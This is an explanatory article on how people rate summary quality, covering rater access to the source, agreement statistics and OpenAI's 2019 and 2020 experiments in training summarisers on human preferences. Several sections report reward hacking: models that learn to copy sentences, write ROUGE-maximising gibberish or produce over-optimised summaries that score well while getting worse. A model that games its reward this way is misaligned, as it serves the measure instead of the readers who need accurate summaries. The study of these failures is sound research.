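# Human evaluation of summary quality and the role of access to the source text

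## What a rater sees and what a rating measures

In human evaluation of summaries, people judge how well a short text condenses a longer one, called the source. The source may be a news article, a forum post, a story or a whole book. The people who judge are raters, though many papers call them annotators or labelers. Researchers rely on raters because a source has no single right summary. Two good summaries may share hardly a sentence, so a computer cannot mark them against an answer key. Developers use the judgements to compare summarising systems and to check whether cheaper automatic scores are reliable. Since about 2019, they have also used them to train models to produce summaries that raters prefer.

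All of these uses treat a rating as a measurement of quality, but which quality it measures depends a good deal on what the rater could see.

### One news item and two summaries

Take an invented news item of six sentences:

> The council in Harwick voted on Tuesday to close the Mill Street swimming pool. Seven councillors voted for closure and four against. A report by engineers in March found cracks in the pool's main tank. The engineers put the cost of repairs at £2.1 million. The pool will shut on 30 June, and the council will run a free bus to the pool in Denby. A residents' group has collected 3,000 signatures against the closure.

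Summary A is smooth:

> Harwick will lose its Mill Street swimming pool on 30 June after engineers found cracks in the main tank, but the council plans to build swimmers a new one in Denby.

Summary B is plainer:

> Harwick council votes to close Mill Street pool. Main tank has cracks. Repairs would cost £2.1 million. Pool shuts 30 June. Free bus to Denby pool.

Summary A contains one false claim. Denby already has a pool, and the council has promised a bus to it, not a new building. Summary B is entirely correct, but its sentences are terse and clipped.

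In source-free rating, the rater sees only the summaries. The rater can judge the writing, and A is better written. The rater may notice that A and B conflict over Denby but cannot tell which is right, and a rater who sees only A does not even see the conflict. Neither rater can tell from the summaries that both leave out the petition and the vote count.

In source-based rating, the rater sees the article alongside the summaries and can check all of this. The article's fifth sentence settles the Denby question, and the sixth shows one thing that is missing. But raters who have the source may not read it, which takes half a minute for six sentences and days for a novel.

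Reference-based rating replaces the article with a reference summary, which a person has written from the same source and which serves as the standard. Suppose an editor wrote this one:

> The Mill Street pool in Harwick will close on 30 June because its main tank has cracks.

The rater now checks each summary for the four things in the reference, which are the pool, the closure, the date and the cracks. Both A and B contain all four, so they tie. Denby does not appear in the reference, so neither the false claim in A nor the correct line about the bus in B affects the score. Liu, Fabbri and colleagues (2022) had people rate the same summaries in several of these arrangements. Their paper, *Revisiting the Gold Standard*, explains that this method treats the reference as the gold standard of salience, meaning that it assumes the reference includes all of the important information in the source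 and nothing else. They add that the references in common datasets may not deserve that status.

### Coherence, coverage, faithfulness, factuality

A summary can be good in several ways, and a rater needs different information to judge different qualities. *The QCET Taxonomy of Standard Quality Criterion Names and Definitions* (Belz, Mille and Thomson, 2025) sorts the criteria used across language technology by what the output is judged against. Some criteria concern the output alone, while others compare it with the input, with one or more target outputs, or with a frame of reference outside all of these.

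Raters can judge a summary's coherence without seeing the source. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, an OpenAI paper on summaries of Reddit posts, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) gave raters unusually explicit instructions. For coherence, they asked "how coherent is the summary on its own?" A perfectly clear summary gets full marks, so A would do well.

Coverage is how much of the source's important information the summary contains. To judge it, a rater needs the source, or at least a trusted reference in its place. A rater who reads only the summary can sometimes sense that something is missing but cannot know what.

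Raters also need the source to judge faithfulness. A summary is faithful if the source supports everything in it. Stiennon and colleagues had raters score this as "accuracy", and any detail absent from the post, however small, capped the score at 5 out of 7.

Factuality, unlike faithfulness, is whether the content is true in the world, even if the source doesn't contain it. If a summary of the Harwick story added that the pool opened in 1964, and the town archive confirmed the date, the addition would be factual but unfaithful. If the newspaper had misprinted the repair cost, Summary B would repeat the error, so it would be faithful but false on that point. To judge factuality, a rater needs evidence beyond the source.

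In *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) checked separately whether summaries were supported by the source and whether they were true. For each of 500 BBC articles, they collected one-sentence summaries from four systems and the one written by the BBC's journalist. Three trained annotators compared each summary with its article and marked every stretch of text that the article did not support. They distinguished between intrinsic errors, which garble material from the source (such as the new pool in Denby), and extrinsic additions, which bring in material from elsewhere. Three annotators then judged whether each of the 1,869 system summaries with unsupported text was true, with access to Wikipedia and Google Search as well as the article.

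The best system produced faithful summaries 26.9% of the time, and another 7.8% of its summaries were unfaithful but true. Those systems are long obsolete, but the finding about the BBC's own summaries is more durable. In 76.9% of them, all three annotators agreed that at least one word lacked support in the article. Journalists had written these summaries as introductions and included background that the rest of the article did not repeat. Maynez and colleagues presumed that these additions were true and did not check them. A reference summary can therefore fail a test of faithfulness, and a system that imitates such references will learn to add details that the source does not support.

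Maynez and colleagues report no consensus among researchers on whether a summary may include true information from outside the source. They would allow it where it makes the summary better, but a doctor who wants to know what is in a patient's record presumably would not.

Researchers also use these names less consistently than the definitions suggest. Belz and colleagues cite three papers that each reported a score for "fluency". One meant that the text was grammatical, another also required correct logic, and the third hardly defined the term. In an earlier survey, they found more than 200 names for criteria in the literature, but only 71 distinct criteria once they had worked out what each study assessed. Readers therefore learn rather little from a report of better "quality" or "accuracy" until they also know what the raters were asked and what they saw on screen.

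### Scores and choices

Raters record a judgement either as a score or as a choice. When scoring, they give each summary a number, for instance from 1 to 7, and sometimes a separate number for each quality. On the accuracy scale of Stiennon and colleagues, A would get about 4 because of the Denby claim, since 4 is the score for a summary with at least one substantial contradiction of the post. B would get 7. A would probably score higher than B on coherence. A drawback of scales is that two raters who think equally well of a summary may give it different scores, such as 5 and 6.

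A pairwise comparison avoids that problem by showing two summaries of the same source and asking which is better. The rater must give a single answer, and so has to weigh smooth prose against a false claim. The guidance that Stiennon and colleagues wrote for comparisons listed six dimensions, generally with more weight on those nearer the top, and placed clarity above accuracy. Two raters who see the same flaws in the two summaries may still choose differently. A comparison also doesn't show whether the preferred summary is good, since the other may just be worse.

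To find out how far such judgements can be relied on, researchers have several people rate the same items and measure how often they agree. The simplest measure is percentage agreement, but it overstates the raters' reliability when chance alone would produce a lot of agreement. Two people who choose between pairs of summaries by tossing coins will agree about half the time. Artstein, writing on the annotation of text, gives a more extreme case, in which annotators search about 19,000 words and symbols for an item that makes up about 1% of them. If two annotators each mark 200 places and none of them match, they still agree on 98% of the text, because both left it unmarked.

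Krippendorff's alpha corrects for this. Its formula is

α = 1 − D_o / D_e

where D_o is the disagreement that the raters show and D_e is the disagreement that chance would produce, given how often they use each label. Perfect agreement gives 1, and agreement no better than chance gives 0. In a worked example from Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, two observers label ten items 0 or 1 and agree on six. The observed disagreement is therefore 0.4. Between them they have used 0 fourteen times and 1 six times, and two labels drawn at random from those twenty would differ with probability 2 × 14 × 6 / (20 × 19), or 0.442. Alpha is 1 − 0.4/0.442, about 0.095. Sixty per cent agreement turns out to be worth almost nothing.

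When raters score on a scale, alpha can weight each disagreement by its size, so a 6 against a 7 counts much less than a 1 against a 7. Alpha values vary a lot in summary evaluation. Liu and colleagues report about 0.76 for raters who only had to mark whether a single short fact appeared in a summary, a task that leaves little room for taste. They report 0.66 and 0.49 for two earlier collections of crowd workers' ratings.

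### Why agreement is not accuracy

Alpha takes out luck. It does not show that the raters are right.

Suppose that one summary in every pair really is better, and that each rater picks it with probability p, independently of the others. Two raters agree when both are right or both are wrong, which has probability p² + (1 − p)². On the comparisons that Stiennon and colleagues used for training, raters agreed with each other 72% of the time, which gives a p of about 0.83. A majority of three raters would then be right with probability p³ + 3p²(1 − p), or about 92%. Agreement as low as 72% could therefore come from fairly accurate raters, and collecting more votes on each pair would make the majority judgment more accurate.

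The equation has another solution, p of about 0.17. Raters who are wrong five times out of six agree with each other as often as raters who are right five times out of six. We therefore can't determine from the agreement figure alone whether raters are usually right or usually wrong, though nobody takes the second possibility very seriously for summaries.

The most worrying assumption is that raters make their errors independently. Suppose that in one comparison out of five the worse summary is the smoother one, as with A, and that the raters, who are not checking the source, all wrongly choose it. For overall agreement to be 72%, they must agree on 65% of the other pairs, which requires p to be about 0.77 on those pairs. Each rater is then right only 62% of the time overall, and a majority of three about 70%. A majority of a thousand would be right about 80% of the time, and adding more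 raters would not help, because they would all still be wrong on the remaining fifth.

Independent errors and a shared bias can produce nearly the same agreement rates. Stiennon and colleagues report that taking the majority choice of three raters raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%. If raters and researchers all err independently at the same rate, the expected agreement after the majority vote is 78%. If they all share the one-in-five bias, it is 76%. The paper gives margins of two to four points for similar figures, so the data fit both explanations.

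Checking raters against experts therefore exposes a bias only if the experts do not share it, and discussion among the experts does not settle whether they do. The researchers agreed on roughly 65% to 80% of comparisons, depending on difficulty, and on about 95% of those they had discussed. Discussion may have corrected mistakes or spread them, and agreement would rise either way. Evidence that does not come from opinion would help, such as errors that the experimenter planted and can therefore count.

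### Training a model on what raters prefer

Preference training uses choices like these to train a summariser. In Stiennon and colleagues' version, raters first compare pairs of summaries of the same post. The researchers then train a reward model, which takes in a post and a summary and outputs one number, so that the difference between two summaries' numbers predicts the log odds that a rater will prefer one to the other. Finally, they use reinforcement learning to adjust the summariser towards producing summaries that the reward model scores highly. A penalty keeps the summariser from drifting far from its starting point, because the reward model has learned from a limited range of summaries and its scores become less reliable further outside that range.

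A reward model's scores can differ from the judgments of the raters it imitates, and those judgments can differ from actual quality. Hard training can exploit either gap, so that a measure keeps rising while actual quality stalls or falls, which is called over-optimisation. Raters are in a position to notice when the reward model departs from their judgments, but they may not notice when their own judgments depart from actual quality.

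The gap between a stand-in and the raters is the easier one to see, and the standard example is older than reward models. Chin-Yew Lin's *ROUGE* (2004) introduced a family of automatic scores that count the words, word sequences and word pairs a summary shares with reference summaries. (The name stands for Recall-Oriented Understudy for Gisting Evaluation.) ROUGE-1 in its simplest form is the share of the reference's words that appear in the summary. The Harwick reference has 17 words. Summary A contains 14 of them and B contains 11, so A scores 82% and B 65%. The false claim about Denby doesn't lower A's score, and A's lead comes from "the", "in", "will", "on" and "its". ROUGE-2 counts pairs of adjacent words, and ROUGE-L uses the longest sequence of words that both texts contain in the same order, gaps allowed. On the BBC summaries, Maynez and colleagues found correlations of only 0.16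 to 0.20 between the ROUGE scores and human judgements of faithfulness, and weaker ones with factuality.

Paulus, Xiong and Socher (2017), in *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization*, trained a summariser directly on ROUGE. The experiment used small recurrent networks of a kind developers no longer use for this work, but it remains a very clear case. They built three versions for news articles. The supervised version learned to predict the reference summaries word by word. Another then went through reinforcement learning with ROUGE-L as the reward, and a third mixed the two objectives. For 100 articles, five crowd workers scored each summary from 1 to 10 for readability and for relevance, meaning how well it captured the important parts of the article. They could see the article and the reference summary but did not know where each summary came from.

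| Training | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-L | Readability | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 38.30 | 35.49 | 6.76 | 7.14 |
| ROUGE-L reward only | 41.16 | 39.08 | 4.18 | 6.32 |
| Mixed | 39.87 | 36.90 | 7.04 | 7.45 |

The version with the best ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-L scores had the worst ratings on both counts. One of its summaries, of a report on the racing driver Jenson Button, starts well and then becomes incoherent: "Lewis Hamilton has. In 11 races. . The race. To lead 2,000 laps." That summary scored 50 on ROUGE-1, while the supervised version's summary of the same article scored 42. When the researchers used ROUGE-2 as the reward instead, the summaries reached the maximum length and often broke off mid-sentence.

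The raters caught the problem with that output at once because it is visible without the article. Reward models can fail in a similar way. Stiennon and colleagues asked people which summaries they preferred and found that, under heavy optimisation, an early reward model's scores became inversely related to those preferences.

Human ratings cannot reveal the gap between raters' judgement and actual quality, because that judgement is itself in question. The mixed version's summary of the Button story is written in whole sentences, but one of them is nonsense: "Button was his team mate in the 11 races in Bahrain." The eleven races in the article concern Hamilton and Nico Rosberg, who drove for Mercedes, while Button drove for McLaren and did not start in Bahrain. Yet the mixed version had the best average ratings of the three. Raters gave two scores, neither of which covered factual errors.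 If the researchers had used those ratings as the reward instead of ROUGE, the broken sentences would probably have disappeared, since raters plainly disliked them, but little in the ratings would have discouraged the team-mate error.

Liu and colleagues warn that language models trained on human feedback may overfit to preferences that raters bring to the task regardless of the source. In the Harwick case, raters who see no article would choose A. A model trained on their choices would produce more summaries like A, and if the same raters then tested the new model, again without the article, they would report that it had improved.

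## OpenAI's summary experiments of 2019 and 2020

In OpenAI's first attempt to train a summariser on human preferences, the raters could see the source text and were told to read it, but they rewarded something the researchers had not asked for. Stiennon and colleagues, several of whom had worked on that first attempt, designed the 2020 experiment to avoid the same problem.

### A model that learned to copy

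Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, started from GPT-2, a language model with 774 million parameters, which is small by current standards. They had it summarise Reddit posts and news articles from CNN and the *Daily Mail*. The reference summaries were the TL;DRs ("too long; didn't read") that Reddit writers often add to their own posts, and the bullet-point highlights that the two outlets publish with their articles.

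Freelancers working for the data company Scale AI saw each text with four summaries and chose the best one. Their instructions were to read the text first. According to the instructions, a good summary is useful, states the important points accurately and makes sense on its own, while a bad one includes information that the text does not contain. The instructions did not mention copying.

For each kind of text, the main model learned from 60,000 choices. The researchers collected them "online", meaning that raters judged the summariser's newest output during training. As the answers came in, the researchers retrained the reward model 19 times to keep it current with the kinds of summary the summariser had begun to produce.

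The summariser ended up copying whole sentences from the source. OpenAI's post about the experiment, *Fine-tuning GPT-2 from human preferences* (2019), gives the share of sentences in each system's summaries that do not appear in the source. The table shows those figures beside the paper's results on accuracy and preference. Each cell gives the result for Reddit posts first and news articles second.

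| Summaries | New sentences | Accurate, out of 30 | Raters preferred the copying model |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 with no training on summaries | 96.3% / 91.7% | 6 / 6 | 96% / 91% |
| GPT-2 trained to imitate references | 96.9% / 83.6% | 8 / 19 | 97% / 80% |
| Imitation first, then raters' choices | 94.0% / 69.6% | 11 / 20 | 80% / 74% |
| Raters' choices only (the copying model) | 29.0% / 2.5% | 26 / 29 | |
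| References | 98.9% / 96.7% | not checked | 96% / 84% |
| First three sentences of the source | 0%, by design | not checked | 45% / 40% |

The authors checked accuracy themselves and passed a summary only if the text supported everything in it, so they were measuring faithfulness. For the last column, three raters compared summaries of each of 1,024 texts, and the majority vote determined the result.

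Copying clearly helped with faithfulness. The systems that paraphrased did it badly, swapping names or merging parts of different sentences. Ziegler and colleagues offer one explanation for why training made copying more frequent. GPT-2 sometimes copied even before training, and its copied sentences were accurate, so raters who penalised inaccuracy tended to choose them. On this account, the raters roughly followed their instructions, and the researchers had forgotten to ask for anything more than accurate extracts.

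The bottom two rows of the table don't fit that account so well. Raters chose the copying model's summaries over the references 96% of the time on Reddit posts and 84% on news. Yet they liked the first three sentences of the source a little better than the model's summaries, though nobody had selected those sentences for importance, and chose them over the references 97% of the time on Reddit posts and 89% on news. In the Harwick story, the first three sentences report the decision to close the pool, the seven-to-four vote, and the cracks in the tank. They are faithful, but a swimmer who reads only those sentences doesn't learn when the pool will shut.

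Reporters put the main facts first, so the opening of a news article is often a fair summary of it. This could justify the raters' preference for the first three sentences of news articles, but it doesn't apply to Reddit posts, where they preferred the first three sentences by an even wider margin. About one in eight of those posts opened with a word like "hi", "okay" or "so".

The researchers also looked at the references and disagreed with the raters; OpenAI says they found the references accurate and better at capturing the overall message. The company's explanation was that raters wanted to work quickly, and could do so by following the rule "if the summary copies, then select it." A rater who follows this rule checks the source only for a matching sentence. This takes a few seconds and catches invented facts, but not omissions.

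### What the raters shared with each other

The agreement figures support that diagnosis, perhaps more strongly than the authors say. Ziegler and colleagues took 100 questions that several raters had already answered and had two authors answer each one. Each question offered four summaries, so chance agreement would be 25%. On Reddit posts, two authors chose the same summary 61% of the time, two raters 46%, and an author and a rater only 38%. (The paper's main text gives 46% for agreement between authors and raters, but its appendix lists 46% as the rate between raters.)

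It is odd that the last of these figures is the lowest. If raters and authors had been looking for the same thing and the raters had just been sloppier, then agreement between an author and a rater should fall somewhere between 46% and 61%. Suppose that one of the four summaries really is the best, and that each person either picks it or picks one of the other three at random. If one person picks the best with probability p and another with probability q, they agree with probability

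pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)/3

The raters' 46% gives a p of about 0.65, and the authors' 61% gives a q of about 0.77. An author and a rater should then agree about 53% of the time. They actually agreed 38% of the time, plus or minus 5 points.

The same paper also reports agreement on an easier task, in which raters read a passage of fiction and chose the most cheerful continuation. Two raters agreed 38% of the time and two authors 62%, so the formula predicts that an author and a rater would agree 47% of the time. They agreed 44% of the time, well within the margin of error. The raters seem to have applied the authors' standard less carefully on that task, but to have used a different standard on summaries. Collecting more votes can't remove a bias that the raters share. A hundred questions is a small sample, but all of these summaries came from GPT-2 before it was trained on the raters' choices,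 so the mismatch existed before training and training built on it.

Scale's quality control was poorly suited to catching this. The company had a small group of trusted raters answer many questions, and used those on which several of them agreed as test questions. It mixed these in with the real questions and dropped freelancers who did poorly on the tests. This removes people who answer at random, but not people who take a shortcut that the trusted raters also take, and it might even favour them. Online collection made the problem worse, because Scale had only about half an hour to return a judgement on each new summary. By the time it identified a poor worker, some of that person's answers could already have been used to train the reward model.

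Training on more choices of the same kind did not reliably help. On Reddit posts, raters preferred a model trained on 30,000 choices to one trained on 60,000 in 60% of comparisons, though the researchers attributed this to noise. They also called it "perilous" to test a model with the same pool of people whose choices trained it, because training rewards the model for exploiting any quirk in how those people work.

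### A different way of rating

OpenAI reported in *Learning to summarize with human feedback*, the post that accompanied the paper by Stiennon and colleagues, that its earlier raters often gave high ratings to summaries the researchers thought were average. For the new experiment, it hired about 80 contractors and paid them by the hour, which removed one reason to hurry. The researchers trained each contractor, held individual video calls, answered questions in a shared chat room and kept checking how often the contractors agreed with the researchers' own judgments. They also switched from online data collection, in which judgments arrive during training, to large batches. After the contractors judged each batch, the researchers trained on everything collected so far before sending out the next.

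Stiennon and colleagues collected about 65,000 comparisons, only slightly more than the 60,000 choices used to train each of the main 2019 models. Nearly all the extra effort went into improving the quality of each comparison.

Stiennon and colleagues also changed the order in which raters read the texts. Raters first read each summary and wrote down what it seemed to mean, which the paper calls a "naive interpretation". They then read the post and compared the summaries.

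The order matters because people who know the story fill in a summary's gaps without noticing. For example, a summary of the Harwick article might read "Denby gets free bus after pool vote." Someone who has just read the article will take this to mean that Harwick's council will run a bus to Denby for Harwick's swimmers. Someone who hasn't read it will probably think that the people of Denby are getting a new bus service, and may also think that the vote took place there. The summary is meant for the second reader. Raters can't read it as that person would once they have read the article, so they have to interpret the summary first.

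The same rater therefore interprets the summary without the source and then judges it against the source. The naive interpretation alone can reveal that a summary is unclear, but not that it is false. Summary A, with its new pool in Denby, is clear but false. A rater who has written down "Denby is getting a new pool" and then reads about a bus is probably more likely to notice the conflict than one who read the article first and skimmed the summary afterwards.

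Raters then recorded their preference on a 9-point scale, from confident that one summary was better to confident that the other was. The scale recorded whether a preference was slight or clear, which a simple choice between the two summaries would not.

Raters now agreed with researchers 77% of the time, with a margin of 2 points, and researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time, with a margin of 4. The margins overlap, so the figures give no reason to think that raters understood the researchers better than the researchers understood one another. These figures are harder to compare with those of 2019, when people chose among four summaries instead of two. One way is to divide the agreement beyond chance by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance. On this measure, agreement between researchers was 48% in 2019 and 46% in 2020, while agreement between a researcher and a rater rose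 from 17% to 54%.

That is a large change, even allowing for the different summaries that people judged in the two years. It shows that the raters had learned the researchers' idea of a good summary, but not that the idea is right. OpenAI acknowledges that researchers' judgements are probably the wrong gold standard for tasks where people disagree about what a model should do, though it thought that question fairly straightforward for summaries of Reddit posts.

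### How choices become a reward

Let r(x, y) be the number that the reward model gives to summary y of post x. For every comparison in the data, the researchers calculate a loss, which training then reduces:

loss = −log σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₀))

Here y₁ is the summary the rater chose, y₀ is the one the rater rejected, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns any number into a probability. If the reward model scores two summaries 1.5 and 0.5, the difference is 1, and the model in effect predicts that a rater will choose the first with probability 0.73. The loss is 0.31 if the rater chose the first and 1.31 if the rater chose the second. If raters choose the first 73% of the time, a difference of 1 gives the lowest average loss.

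The reward model learns how often raters choose one summary over another, but the data don't record their reasons. Training therefore treats a preference for correct facts the same way as a preference for length. Because the model gives each summary a single score, good prose can offset a false claim if raters have preferred well-written summaries despite their errors.

When the researchers train the summariser, they combine this number with the penalty for drifting. The quantity they maximise is

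R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log[π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)]

where π(y|x) is the probability that the summariser in training would write summary y for post x, and π₀(y|x) is the probability that it would have done so at the start. For Stiennon and colleagues, the start was a model that had learned to imitate the TL;DRs. If the new model is 100 times as likely as the old one to write a certain summary, the logarithm is 4.6, and the penalty is 4.6β. The average of the logarithm over the new model's summaries is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL, which measures how far the model has moved. A large β keeps it close to the start, and a small β lets it go further in pursuit of reward.

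The penalty also discourages the summariser from writing the same thing every time. Ziegler and colleagues left the penalty out of a test in which an automatic classifier rewarded positive sentiment. One of the resulting texts began "! These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily!"

OpenAI reported that, with the penalty in place, raters preferred the summaries of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on human choices to those of a 12-billion-parameter model that had only learned to imitate references. Raters also preferred the smaller model's summaries to the TL;DRs that people had written. *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2024) was the first open reproduction of the work. It used models from another family and confirmed that larger models gain more from this training.

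Raters also found it harder to tell apart summaries from the model trained on human choices. When they compared two summaries from a model trained only by imitation, they agreed with each other about 69% of the time in one set of comparisons and 71% in another, with margins of two or three points. When both summaries came from the model trained on human choices, agreement fell to 60.4%, with a margin of about six points. The top of that range, about 66%, is just below the other two ranges, so the drop is probably real, but its size is quite uncertain.

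If one summary in each pair is better and raters err independently, 60.4% agreement implies that each rater picks the better summary about 73% of the time, compared with 81% or 82% for the imitation model's summaries. Given the margin of error, the 73% could be anywhere from about 65% to 79%. A majority vote of three raters would be right about 82% of the time, which is still useful.

A shared bias would make the 60.4% agreement rate much more worrying. Suppose again that all raters wrongly choose the smoother summary in one pair out of five. They then need to agree on only 50.5% of the remaining pairs, barely more than chance, to reach that rate. Each rater would be right on about 44% of all pairs, which is worse than chance. Nothing in the paper suggests that this happened, but the agreement rate doesn't rule it out.

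The most likely explanation is that training pushes all of a model's summaries towards a high reward, so two summaries of the same post end up close in quality. Sometimes neither is better, and then it makes little sense to ask how often raters are right. Training may instead remove the mistakes raters notice and leave the ones they miss, but testing this requires summaries whose errors the experimenter already knows. In either case, the next batch of comparisons is noisier than the last, when the reward model has finer differences to learn.

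### Too much optimisation

Stiennon and colleagues tested how far a summariser can be optimised for a high reward before the reward stops reflecting raters' preferences. They trained a series of summarisers against one early reward model, with a weaker KL penalty each time, and raters compared each summariser's output with the reference summaries. The paper plots how often raters preferred the summariser's output, and how often the reward model predicted they would, against the KL divergence.

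As optimisation increases, predicted and actual preference both rise at first. Predicted preference then keeps climbing, while actual preference levels off and then drops. The most heavily optimised summariser had a KL of 250 from the starting model. Summaries could be at most 48 tokens long (a token is a word or part of one), so the KL was at least 5.2 per token. A typical token in these summaries was therefore about 180 times less likely under the starting model than under the new one.

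OpenAI reports that the summaries at the peak had roughly the same predicted reward as the top 1% of human-written references. It seems natural for problems to begin there, since the reward model had presumably been trained on few better summaries, and any higher score was extrapolation.

In the post's example, a 28-year-old man who surfs and snowboards writes that he wants to take up gymnastics, asks whether it is too late, and mentions at the end that he lives in San Jose. The over-optimised summary begins "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby citing logistics reasons". It then refers to damage to his fitness progress "both personally and academically" and ends with an obscene plea to change "this" policy, though he mentions no policy.

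Even without the post, raters would have seen the misspellings and swearing. With it, they could also see that the man gives no logistical reasons, doesn't mention studying, and asks whether he is too old, which the summary leaves out. Raters marked such summaries down, which is why the actual curve falls where the predicted one keeps rising. This safeguard depended on raters being able to read the whole source in about a minute, which was not possible with the books OpenAI turned to next.

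OpenAI's example summary from ordinary optimisation has a less obvious fault. It ends, "Is it too late for me given I live in San Jose CA?" The post's writer mentioned San Jose in passing, but the summary presents it as the reason it might be too late. The sentence reads smoothly and every fact in it comes from the post, so a hurried rater could easily miss the error.

Later work has found the same rise and fall in many settings, though usually with a large reward model in place of the human judge. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) fitted equations to this pattern and found that a KL penalty brought no measurable gain in true reward at a given distance from the starting model. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, reports that retraining the reward model on fresh human feedback slows the problem, with smaller gains each round. In *Revisiting scaling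 laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) conclude that the distance a model can usefully move from its start grows only with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, so doubling the comparisons from 60,000 to 120,000 would extend it by roughly 6%.

### Adjusting for length

Raters tended to prefer longer summaries, and this affected the 2020 model. OpenAI reports that its models came to write summaries of the greatest length allowed. Raters preferred the 6.7-billion-parameter model's summaries to the reference summaries about 70% of the time, and length may account for some of that preference.

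To estimate how much, Stiennon and colleagues fitted a logistic regression to the comparisons. In its simplest form, for one model against the references, it looks like this:

log odds of preferring the model's summary = a + b × log(length of model's summary / length of reference)

The coefficient b measures how strongly raters' choices go with relative length, and a measures whatever advantage the model has apart from that. When the two summaries are equally long, the ratio is 1 and its logarithm is 0, so only a remains. Raters' estimated preference for the model's summary at equal length was about 65%. Controlling for length reduced the model's lead over an even split from 20 points to 15, so length accounted for about a quarter of the lead.

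Those five points can't be attributed to bias alone, because a longer summary can contain more of the post, and raters who have the post may reward it for that. Raters may also prefer long summaries regardless of the source, which is the kind of input-independent preference that worried Liu and colleagues. The regression removes both effects. The 65% figure is more useful to a reader who wants the best summary of a fixed length, while a reader who doesn't mind a few extra words might reasonably use the 70% figure.

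*Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025), another survey, describes such length-controlled evaluation as widely adopted, because reward models learn people's preference for long answers. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), however, studied methods that learn from preferences without a separate reward model, and found that correcting for length during training did not reduce over-optimisation and may have made it worse.

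### A second look at the references

In 2019 the researchers thought the reference summaries were better than the raters had judged them to be. The 2020 experiment let them check this view with people they trusted more.

Stiennon and colleagues report that simple methods of copying sentences from Reddit posts did poorly with raters in 2020. This was not an exact repeat of the 2019 experiment, because the summaries were shorter and the posts were selected differently. Still, the 2019 raters had preferred copied openings to the reference summaries 97% of the time, and it's hard to see what besides the change in how people rated could have reversed such a strong preference.

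For news articles, however, the trained raters, who scored the summaries from 1 to 7, again preferred the first three sentences of the article to the published highlights, partly because the three sentences were about 50% longer. The three sentences still scored slightly higher after an adjustment for length, and the researchers wondered whether the raters were making a mistake. In a sample of 143 cases, the researchers found 20 in which the rater had scored the first three sentences at least 3 points higher than the highlights, and they read the raters' explanations for those 20.

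In 13 of the 20 cases, the reference had left out one of the article's key points, and in 10 it contained information that was not in the article, so at least three references had both faults. The researchers concluded that the raters had judged reasonably and that using the highlights as reference summaries was potentially a problem.

They picked these 20 cases because the references had done so badly in them, so the proportions are a poor guide to the other 123. Even so, at least 10 of the 143 references, or 7%, added something that the article did not support. Faults in one reference out of seven cannot alone explain why the 2019 raters preferred the opening sentences of news articles 89% of the time, and the copying shortcut probably still explains much of that preference. But some of those choices may have been sound, and the researchers had been too generous in calling the references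 accurate.

The highlights had failed partly because raters could not see the headlines, which the dataset leaves out. CNN and the *Daily Mail* wrote the highlights for people who had already read the headline, so a highlight did not need to repeat the main news. Raters had the rest of the article, but to them a highlight that relied on the headline looked like a summary that had missed the point.

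## One set of summaries rated with and without the article

In OpenAI's 2020 experiment, raters formed an impression of each summary before reading the post but recorded a preference only afterwards, so the data can't show how often the post changed their minds. Liu and colleagues came closer to measuring this by having people rate the same summaries of news articles with and without the article. The two sets of ratings agreed closely about which summarising systems were better, so raters who have the source may not be using it much.

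The summaries came from 12 systems that had each summarised the same 100 articles from CNN and the *Daily Mail*. Developers had trained all 12 on the outlets' highlights, which also served as the reference summaries. The raters were workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do short tasks for pay. They needed at least 10,000 approved tasks and had to pass a test. The researchers collected three ratings of every summary in each arrangement.

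| Arrangement | Shown with the summaries | What the rater decides | Krippendorff's alpha |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source-free | Nothing | How good each summary is, if it condenses a longer news article (1 to 5) | 0.35 |
| Source-based | The article | How well each summary captures the article's key points (1 to 5) | 0.22 |
| Reference-based | The reference summary | How similar the information in the two is (1 to 5) | 0.27 |
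| Fact matching | The reference summary and a list of short facts from it | Whether each fact is in the summary | 0.75 |

The source-based question is about coverage, meaning whether a summary contains all the important points and only those. It doesn't mention errors, so the experiment can't show how well raters who have the article catch a false claim, such as the new pool in Denby.

Raters agreed with each other less when they had the article than when they didn't, even though it gave them a common standard. They may have had different views of what mattered in the article, or some may have read it more carefully than others.

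### From the Pyramid to single facts

Fact matching is an attempt to avoid overall scores, which had a poor record with untrained raters. Gillick and Liu (2010), in *Non-Expert Evaluation of Summarization Systems is Risky*, found that Mechanical Turk workers could not reproduce experts' rankings of summarising systems, and asked whether a summary's content can be separated from its linguistic quality at all.

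The Pyramid method, which Nenkova and Passonneau introduced in 2004, separates the two by breaking the content into facts. Experts list every fact in several reference summaries of the same source and merge the duplicates. Each fact's weight is the number of references that contain it, which serves as an estimate of its importance. If four editors had summarised the Harwick article, and all four had mentioned the closure but only one the petition, the closure would count four times as much. Someone then checks which of the facts appear in a system's summary and adds up their weights.

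The Pyramid method is also slow and needs trained staff. Shapira, Gabay and colleagues (2019), in *Crowdsourcing Lightweight Pyramids for Manual Summary Evaluation*, had crowd workers write the facts instead, skipped the merging and weighting, and checked a sample of 32 facts per topic. On one set of summaries, the resulting system scores correlated at 0.74 with the original Pyramid scores, compared with 0.60 for experts' overall scores. On an older set, both figures were 0.81. The crowdsourced scores were also more stable. When the researchers scored eight systems a second time, the scores changed by 10% on average, compared with 24% for crowd workers' overall scores in a similar test by Gillick and Liu. The stability figures are stronger evidence than the correlations, since a method modelled on the Pyramid has an advantage when the Pyramid is the standard.

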